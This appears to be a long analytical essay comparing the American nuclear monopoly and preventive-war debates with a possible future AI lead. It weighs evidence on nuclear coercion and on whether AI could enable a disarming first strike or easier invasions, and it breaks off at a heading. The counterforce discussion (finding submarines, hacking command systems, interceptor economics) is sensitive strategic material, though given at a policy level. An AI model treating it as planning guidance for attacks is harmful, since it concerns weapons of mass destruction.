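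Through 1948 a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. Only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry atomic bombs, all at one base in New Mexico, and they could not reach most Soviet cities and return without airfields abroad. Strategic Air Command, created in 1946 to deliver the bombs, was badly trained. When its crews practised a night attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, none completed the mission as planned.

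In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to study what an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The plan called for 133 bombs, more than the United States had that year. The committee reported in May 1949 that the attack would neither defeat the Soviet Union nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The chiefs still kept the offensive at the centre of their war plans because they had few alternatives.

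By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. CNDP puts the American arsenal at 3,057 weapons in 1955 and 27,387 in 1962, and the Soviet arsenal at 200 and 3,322 in the same years. The United States could therefore do far more damage in the early 1950s, after losing its monopoly, than while it had one.

### What the government tried instead

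The United States first tried to trade its monopoly away. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once inspections were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and controls set up later. It also expected other countries to outvote it in any such authority, as a commenter on KatjaGrace's post points out. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Baruch Plan would have stopped that effort while the United States still had its bombs, and the talks failed.

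In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. In July Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. He left Moscow to infer a nuclear threat, although the planes he sent could not carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft flew food and coal into the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

American officials concluded that atomic diplomacy had worked in Berlin. The evidence that it deterred Soviet attacks is better than the evidence that it forced Stalin to end the blockade. Soviet forces did not shoot down the airlift's transport aircraft, and the American bombers may have helped to deter them. But the blockade continued for ten months after the bombers arrived, and the success of the airlift is enough to explain why Stalin lifted it.

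### The case for attacking first

Some people wanted to use the monopoly much more aggressively. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country that was not a firm ally. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

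The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, also favoured an ultimatum. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and should be willing to fight if it refused. He thought Moscow would probably give in. People still argue about whether some of his remarks went beyond this proposal. Russell later denied that he had ever held such views, but admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had.

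Preventive war means war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea became widespread among American planners after 1945. Its supporters often expressed it cryptically because it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first.

Calls for preventive war became more open after the first Soviet nuclear test. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. Days later, the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general who ran its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address, calling it a weapon of dictators.

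The US government had already considered the question in secret. In January 1950 Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb and ordered a review of American aims in peace and war. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote the resulting document, NSC 68, between February and April. Nitze thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

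In NSC 68, Nitze's team considered a preventive attack and advised against it. They judged that bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet armies could still take most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. They proposed a rapid military build-up, to be well advanced by 1954, when they expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) identifies NSC 68 as one of the earliest statements of the aim of "atomic superiority".

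The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that preventive-war thinking reached much further into the government than this rejection suggests. His 1988 article on the nuclear lead as a "wasting asset" traced how worry about losing it shaped American policy from 1949 to 1954. On his account, officials were cautious in 1950 because the United States was not yet ready for a general war. They were more willing to risk one by 1953, when the military build-up had given them a real advantage. That September, Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. The following year, an advisory group to the Joint Chiefs suggested provoking a war, and Eisenhower rejected the idea.

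Trachtenberg thinks the impulse toward preventive war was stronger than many other scholars do, and a roundtable on his work at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians of foreign policy, identifies this as one of his main disagreements with them. His evidence shows that serious people discussed preventive war at the highest level, but not that the United States came close to starting one, because officials also write memos about options they will never choose.

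### Why the United States held back

The most obvious explanation is a shortage of bombs, which could explain restraint early in the monopoly but not in 1952, when the United States had at least 800 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps 50. In KatjaGrace's discussion of decisive strategic advantage, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year of its monopoly. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The findings of the Joint Chiefs' committee support the second commenter.

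Soviet armies in Europe explain American restraint for more of the period. In 1947 the Soviet Union had a little over 3 million soldiers and the United States about 1.5 million, many of whom were occupying Germany and Japan. The Soviet Union could have responded to an American attack by attacking Western Europe, which the United States most wanted to protect. This remained true after the American arsenal grew, and from the early 1950s Soviet aircraft could also have dropped atomic bombs on London or Paris.

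Public opinion mattered too. Americans had demanded that their soldiers come home in 1945, and polls in the early 1950s found that only a small minority favoured starting a war. This opposition would have made a long build-up to an attack difficult, but it might not have stopped a surprise attack, which the public would have learned about afterwards.

The evidence that moral aversion restrained the United States is mixed. An article on the history site Bunk argues that the leading figures in American foreign policy during the Cold War thought preventive war fundamentally un-American. But *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Defense Department's records, lists earlier presidents who struck first, including James Polk and Theodore Roosevelt. Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of two cities, and his officers planned to bomb 70 more if war came. They objected to starting a war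 but not to killing civilians once one had begun. That objection may have mattered most because it made preventive war embarrassing to propose, so the idea rarely got a full hearing.

The United States also had no plan for governing a defeated Soviet Union. In August 1948, George Kennan's planning staff at the State Department concluded that occupying the whole country was not feasible. American officials knew what occupation involved because they were then helping to run Germany and Japan. After a victory, they would have had to deal with a ruined country spanning eleven time zones, and possibly with a Soviet army in Paris.

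Waiting, by contrast, looked fairly safe. In November 1948 the US government judged that Soviet leaders probably did not intend to start a war, and American money was already helping Western Europe recover. In July 1949 American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the government had little reason to risk a war while it expected about four more years of monopoly.

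The shortage of bombs is probably enough to explain restraint during the monopoly. After 1950, the danger to Europe and the lack of a worthwhile outcome seem to have mattered more. But all these reasons favored restraint, so we cannot tell from the record what would have happened if one of them had been missing, or if Stalin had held the monopoly. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls this kind of work writing the history that never happened. He warns that good historians stress context and uncertainty, while policymakers want general lessons.

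### Does nuclear superiority help a state get its way?

The United States could have used its arsenal to extract concessions without fighting, but political scientists disagree about how well that works. The two best-known statistical studies, published in the same journal issue in January 2013, seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. Their fullest evidence is in the chapter *Standoffs* of a later book, which covers 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, threats succeeded 16% of the time,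 compared with 33% in all other cases. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers.

They give three reasons why nuclear threats fail. Bombs cannot seize a disputed city or free a hostage. Using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And the issue is rarely important enough to the challenger to justify those consequences. In 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* and refused to release its crew despite American threats, presumably because nobody believed the United States would use nuclear weapons to free 82 sailors.

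Kroenig (2013) found in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. His 52 observations represent only 26 pairs of states, because he entered each pair twice, once from each side.

His argument is about how much risk a leader will accept. In a simplified version, a state that stands firm wins a prize worth *V* if its opponent backs down, but runs a risk *p* of a nuclear war that would cost it *C*. Conceding is worth nothing. Standing firm is better as long as

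*(1 − p)·V − p·C > 0*, or *p < V/(V + C)*

Superiority reduces *C*, the loss from a nuclear war, because the state can destroy more of the enemy's weapons or better withstand the war. If *V*, the value of the prize, is 1, cutting *C* from 9 to 4 raises the highest acceptable risk from 10% to 20%. But the loss from a nuclear war is usually vastly greater than the value of the prize. If *C* falls from 999 to 499, the acceptable risk still doubles, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a president in a crisis probably could not tell the two apart.

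The two studies differ partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at explicit or implied threats, while Kroenig looked at crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85% of the cases in the crisis database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 Congo hostage rescue, for example, as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other. Kroenig also asked a different question, whether more warheads help against another nuclear power, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly asked whether having nuclear weapons helps at all. Both could therefore be partly right.

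In some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical models, states with nuclear weapons or stronger armies did significantly worse. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig took this as a sign that something was wrong with the threat dataset. A commenter answered that the result for conventional strength was almost never statistically significant.

A simpler reason strong states might not succeed more often is that they ask for more. Suppose a strong state demands 90% of a disputed territory and a weak one demands 30%, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but on average the strong state gains 45% of the territory and the weak one 15%. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for something similar and found that nuclear states made demands about territory or leadership less often than others, 51% of the time against 72%. Their comparison covers what the demands were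 about, but not how much the states asked for.

Data on crises may also miss successful threats. In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found that the state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win a crisis when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when they are very unequal. They argue that a much weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, and that those that don't give in have so much at stake that they will accept enormous risks. If this is right, a very large lead could bring many quiet concessions and still look useless in the data.

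Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have misread the evidence. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they found that states had made only ten real nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three had at least some success: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They distinguish threats the target expected from those that surprised it. A target that expected the threat had already considered the other side's arsenal when it decided to stand firm, so outsiders can infer little from that arsenal about who will win. A surprised target has to recalculate, and a large nuclear advantage then helps the state making the threat. Japan in 1945 is their clearest case of surprise, although it was already losing the war and Soviet forces attacked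 it in the same week.

Ten threats are too few to support a precise success rate, but they count against the idea that weaker states will simply obey a state with superior weapons. They don't show how much weaker states concede before any threat is made.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A state may have the best AI well before it can use it on a large scale, as the United States did with the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly also ended about four years earlier than US intelligence had thought most likely, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates of how long an AI lead will last.

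The United States and China each have a reason for restraint today that the United States lacked during its nuclear monopoly, as long as nuclear deterrents still work. Each now faces a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have before 1949.

In other respects, the nuclear case probably overstates how hard coercion with AI would be. Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for the failure of nuclear threats apply much less to AI, which is a general-purpose technology. It can guide the drones that help an army take a city. A state can also use it in small ways that are worthwhile even in a minor dispute, such as delaying a rival's trains or stealing its negotiating position. The low success rate of nuclear threats is therefore a poor guide to how AI-backed coercion would go. The 32% success rate for other challengers may be a better starting point, though it still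 means that about two in three of their threats failed.

A government can also use AI at home. Truman could not have used atomic bombs to monitor his opponents or collect taxes, so the question of using them came up only in war or a crisis. Officials who use AI every day for policing and administration may expand its use gradually, without ever facing a single decision about whether to do so.

A lead in AI can also be used more secretly than a nuclear monopoly. An American president who destroyed a city with an atomic bomb could not have concealed it and would have had to defend it to voters and allies. A state that breaks into a rival's networks may never have to admit it, which weakens any restraint from public opinion or moral reputation. AI programmes themselves are easier to hide than nuclear ones, and a capability that a rival does not know about could produce the kind of surprise that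 Downes and Glaser think makes threats more effective.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that AI can speed up its own improvement. The American nuclear lead lost much of its value once the Soviet Union could retaliate. In his contribution to a 2014 post by KatjaGrace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them, and that AI would be an exception only if it brought an abrupt and enormous jump in productivity, which he thought unlikely. If AI did bring such a jump, the incentives of 1950 would be reversed. American officers wanted to attack then because they expected their advantage to shrink, whereas a leader whose advantage was growing could wait, and its rival would be the one with a reason to strike early.

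## Could an AI lead defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent?

A state with a secure second strike can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, so an attacker that destroys most of the state's weapons may still lose several cities to the rest. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say this threat was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. To escape it, a state ahead in AI would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, which is called a disarming first strike, or to stop the surviving weapons from launching or reaching their targets.

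To protect its nuclear weapons, the United States spreads them across silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on large trucks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described ways AI might defeat these protections. An attacker could find and destroy the whole arsenal, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back. People who expect superintelligence also raise the possibility of weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

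### The case that it could

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons, and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

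He expects that gap to extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border to sabotage the rival's nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The Gulf War also offers evidence against him. Coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and a later survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any. The coalition's technological lead was decisive against Iraq's tanks but was not enough to find hidden launchers, though sensors have improved enormously since then.

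Hendrycks and colleagues rely less on any particular weapon. They expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation at once, so a rival might protect its submarines and still lose its deterrent some other way. One of their examples is a "fog of war machine", an AI that hides an attacker's actions behind elaborate deceptions. They also allow for "unknown unknowns", which makes their case hard to check or refute.

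*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives a more concrete version. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the 2030s would bring a century's worth of progress. Before the twelfth submarine first deployed, the science of detecting it would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of its life.

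One possible way to find submarines is with superconducting detectors, which are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. A material that superconducts at higher temperatures would make these detectors easier to use at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for one, although Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough. They present the tenfold speed-up as a scenario and say there are very few measurements of how much AI accelerates science. The scenario also assumes that only the side looking for submarines benefits, but faster science could help the other side build quieter submarines or better decoys.

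The most detailed recent argument is economic. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has survived partly because a disarming strike would be ruinously expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the cost advantage. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork. In his example, the interceptor then costs $100,000, while the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

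But that example depends on a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Judging by Pimpale's own figures, even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve. Research and administration account for roughly 49% to 69% of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI eliminated those costs but left production costs unchanged, rockets would cost roughly a third to a half as much. But Pimpale argues that production costs also include a lot of engineering work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

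### Submarines, trucks, orders and interceptors

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale would add laser-equipped satellites, which he says can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite can observe a submarine only briefly, so he would use underwater drones to follow each one after a satellite found it. The defender can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. Missing even one submarine could ruin the attack, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

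Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, providing images that could be used to train an image-recognition system. AI could help an attacker even without locating each truck exactly. In most public models, the attacker destroys a launcher by bombarding the whole area where it might be, so a smaller search area means fewer warheads. Lalwani describes cheap countermeasures: netting over roads, dummy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Winter-Levy suggests driving the launchers faster.

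An attack on the command system would be meant to stop the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible method, though also the hardest to assess. Hacking might at least delay retaliation while other weapons struck. But a country's forces may still retaliate if its government can't give the order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed, and which may contain an order to retaliate. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

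Missile defence has to work in under 30 minutes against warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, surrounded by decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. Israel could absorb the remaining 1%, about three weapons, because they were not nuclear. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

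### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose the rival has *n* warheads and the attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each one. The average number of survivors is *n(1 − p)*, and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*. For 200 warheads:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
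| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Few military operations succeed 99% of the time against an enemy trying to prevent them, and even that success rate would fail to disarm the rival here in seven cases out of eight. Even a state with no AI can make itself harder to disarm by building a larger arsenal. If it has 600 warheads, an attack with a 99% chance of destroying each one has about a 0.2% chance of destroying them all.

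Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If an attack destroys 99% of the warheads and interceptors stop 90% of the rest, the effect is the same as destroying 99.9% at the start, and the chance that nothing gets through rises from 13% to 82%. The attacker may also accept some losses. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts the attack as a success if it destroys "almost all" of the launchers and the damage from retaliation is tolerable. If each warhead has a 99% chance of being destroyed, there is a 68% chance that no more than two survive, though there are probably few aims for which a president would accept the loss of two cities.

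These figures assume that each warhead is destroyed or survives independently of the others, which is unrealistic. Warheads on the same submarine are lost together if it sinks. If the 200 warheads are spread evenly across ten submarines and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each one, the average number of surviving warheads is still two. But the chance that none survives rises to 90%, and in the other 10% of cases at least 20 survive.

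A hidden flaw in the attacker's system can do more damage. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of the 200 warheads when everything works, but there is a 10% chance that the rival's decoys fool its tracking software and half the warheads survive. The chance of destroying all of them drops from 82% to 74%, and the average number of surviving warheads rises from 0.2 to about ten. Buying more of the same sensors would not help, because they would all run the same software.

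A weakness shared across the rival's nuclear forces helps the attacker. If one piece of malware could block every launch order, a 95% chance that it worked would be better for the attacker than a 99.9% chance against each warhead separately. A state worried about AI therefore has good reason to keep several unrelated ways of ordering retaliation.

### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most thorough reply in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He first objects to assuming that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because someone could then imagine an invention that defeats any defence. An AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders would defeat that country's deterrent, but Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among its five biggest problems. He instead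 asks what even very capable AI would struggle to do.

A state without AGI still has many countermeasures. It can cut its command systems off from outside networks, authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper, and load targets into missiles before launch so that the missiles need no further signals. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

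Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances. A state could also release underwater drones near a port, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 and used them to attack airfields. These options are a good answer to Pimpale's argument about costs, since cheap interceptors cannot stop a bomb in a shipping container. But hiding bombs would be a frightening way to restore deterrence, because they are harder to guard against theft or accident, and the discovery of one could start the war it was meant to prevent.

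Fearon also points to randomisation. If a general chooses a plan by flipping a coin in private, no AI can know the plan before the order goes out, because the information does not exist yet. A launcher crew could choose its route the same way. This would prevent an AI from predicting the route, but it would not stop a satellite from tracking the launcher if it could watch it continuously.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science imply that AI cannot solve the sensor-fusion problem a disarming strike requires, perhaps even with quantum computers. Sensor fusion means working out which readings from different sensors come from the same object. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the readings. A third sensor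 raises that to about 13 trillion, and every decoy adds more.

Results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but air traffic systems combine radar readings every day using approximate methods. Geist's argument is more persuasive here than for air traffic, because the defender deliberately creates difficult cases and an approximate answer could miss a submarine. It still seems safer to conclude that decoys can keep the problem very hard than that no future system could solve it well enough.

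Nobody can realistically test a disarming strike, and this seems to be the obstacle AI is least able to overcome. Thousands of steps have to work on the first attempt, against an enemy that has never shown exactly how it would respond. An attacker cannot try its malware on the rival's real command network, because the rival might take the test for the start of a war. It can run simulations, but these contain only what it already knows. It also cannot improve the strike by watching it fail in small ways every day, as engineers can with an air traffic system.

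Fearon's main real-world example is North Korea. Its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make invading it extremely dangerous, and it has kept them despite American superiority.

North Korea is weaker evidence than it seems that a small nuclear arsenal deters attack. Its conventional weapons also threaten Seoul, as Fearon notes, and nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test. States with small arsenals are also the most exposed to a more capable attacker. Outside estimates put North Korea's arsenal at around 50 warheads. An attack with an independent 99% chance of destroying each warhead would destroy all 50 about 60% of the time, compared with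 13% for an arsenal of 200. A small arsenal may protect a country today only because no attacker can come close to that 99% success rate.

### Erosion and overconfidence

Fearon accepts that AI could gradually make a first strike more likely to succeed, but he expects the rival to notice and respond, at some cost and with new dangers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) largely agree with Christiano that only an extremely rapid leap would give one state a decisive military advantage.

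States do not always respond in time. Winter-Levy described research suggesting that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s than is commonly acknowledged. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, and Moscow was slow to change how it used them. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, so the episode supports both sides. Warnings that deterrence is gradually eroding also have a long history. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading nuclear scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and were still arguing this seventeen years later.

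The outcome therefore depends mostly on how fast the leading state can build new forces compared with how fast the rival can adapt. A lead of a few months hardly threatens a large arsenal, because satellites and drones take years to build. Fearon's argument is much less secure if an intelligence explosion lets one state build them in months while its rival still needs a decade to design a submarine. Even then, the rival could deploy netting and decoys in weeks.

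Fearon also assumes that rulers will understand how uncertain a first strike is. He doubts that many would attempt one deliberately, and thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. But rulers could badly misjudge a first strike's chance of success if they slightly overestimate the reliability of each attack. A president who believes that each attack has a 99.9% chance of working, when the true figure is 99%, will expect an 82% chance of disarming a rival with 200 warheads, when the real chance is 13%. The armed forces cannot run even one realistic trial, and they would need about 300 without a failure to rule out the lower figure with 95% confidence.

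A more capable AI system could make this error more likely if officials had come to trust it after earlier successes. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Most presidents probably would not, but deterrence also has to work on the least cautious one.

The rival's fears matter as much as the leading state's confidence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that decisions depend on what rulers believe AGI can do, so fear of a first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if that strike is impossible. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike to be more likely to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A rival that automated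 its response would be harder to disarm but more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Coercion short of invasion

Fearon's argument is strongest against conquest. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less, and a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, much as in Kroenig's model. A state fighting for its survival will usually outbid one that only wants its territory. As a current example, Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington has little leverage over issues that Moscow considers vital.

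A nuclear deterrent offers much less protection against small demands. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a tariff or a stolen design. Fearon limits his claim to "truly vital interests" and allows that AGI might help a state seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. The leading state could also make many small demands, none worth a nuclear crisis, that together do the rival great harm. The rival's best defence is to treat an early demand as a test and respond more strongly than the issue deserves, which is risky for both states.

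Cold War theorists described a related problem, the stability–instability paradox, in which two states that both fear all-out nuclear war may feel freer to fight each other at lower levels. *Revisiting the Stability–Instability Paradox in AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that low-level aggression raises the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation, and disputes the idea that nuclear stalemate keeps such fighting limited.

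An imperfect ability to disarm a rival could still be useful in bargaining, even though past nuclear threats have a poor record. Pimpale expects a state with such an ability to gain enormous leverage without firing anything. That would be true if the state could protect its own cities almost completely, but it more likely could not. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney calls a state's advantage decisive if it would almost certainly win, and overwhelming if it could win at negligible cost to itself. He thinks that an attempt to disable a large arsenal, even with superintelligence, might leave dozens of warheads working. The attacker's advantage would then be decisive but not overwhelming, so it could destroy its rival but would still have every reason to bargain.

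## Could it make invading and holding weaker states easier?

An invader has to defeat the defending army, seize territory and govern the people who live there, and AI would help with some of these more than others. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent more than eight years trying to stabilise Iraq. Recent wars offer plenty of evidence about how much AI helps with bombing, much less about seizing territory, and very little about occupation.

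### Defeating an army and taking ground

AI has made the clearest difference in targeting. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir that puts drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An operator checks the label, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target in time, and orders the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

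In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the AI system Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This hundredfold reduction in staff applies only to targeting. About 175,000 troops invaded Iraq, so removing 1,980 targeting staff would have made the force about 1% smaller.

AI can also let one operator direct many drones, or keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the radio link. Boyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War*, notes that both the Ukrainian and Russian armies use AI to find targets, pilot drones and support tactical decisions. Planning software can compare thousands of routes and supply schedules in the time a human staff takes to work through a few. The Russian columns that stalled north of Kyiv in March 2022 ran short of fuel and food, and better scheduling might have helped. But Russian leaders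 had assumed that Ukraine would hardly fight, and their planners would have built the same assumption into the software.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in his November 2025 essay for Perry World House that a competent defender would be hard to beat even with AGI. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground slowly. AGI might find the route with the fewest casualties through such a defence, but the attacker would still lose many soldiers. Weisiger thinks AGI might also choose the best available strategy, but that it would still be a gamble. Germany defeated France in 1940 partly by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If Allied commanders had noticed sooner, they could have cut off the German army as it came through the Ardennes.

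He also expects countermeasures, and the war in Ukraine supports this. Both armies jammed each other's drones, then built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and cannot be jammed, and hung nets over roads to catch them. Russia had more soldiers and aircraft than Ukraine, yet it captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. The Fox News opinion article *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought* attributes 96% of Russia's battlefield casualties in a single month to drones. Casualty figures from a war in progress are unreliable, but even a much lower share would mean that drones have made attacking very dangerous.

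Production limits the attacker too. Suppose an army receives *m* drones a day and loses a fraction *f* of its stock each day. The stock settles where deliveries equal losses, at

*N = m/f*

If an army receives 10,000 drones a day and loses 50% of its stock each day, the stock holds steady at 20,000. Better AI that halves the loss rate would double the stock to 40,000, as would doubling factory output. If the defender then pushes losses back up to 50%, the gain disappears. AI might eventually also raise deliveries, *m*, by automating factories, but an invader would need to build those factories before the war.

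Ukraine is a less reliable guide to an invasion of a much weaker state. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies unprepared for modern war, and Iraq's army was already badly outmatched in 2003. A state leading in AI would probably find it easier to defeat such an army. But Ukraine was also weaker than its invader, and it held most of its territory with cheap drones, foreign weapons and a population willing to fight. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the target can get drones and jammers, and keep getting them after the war starts.

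Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AI to be far more decisive. He predicts that after 2030 AI will control the crucial early engagements of a war, and that any military that keeps people approving or supervising each action will lose. His prediction depends on AGI that continuously improves itself. Weisiger, responding to arguments of this kind, says that many of the benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI. If Weisiger is right, some of those benefits should already be visible in the American operations of 2026.

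### Venezuela and Iran

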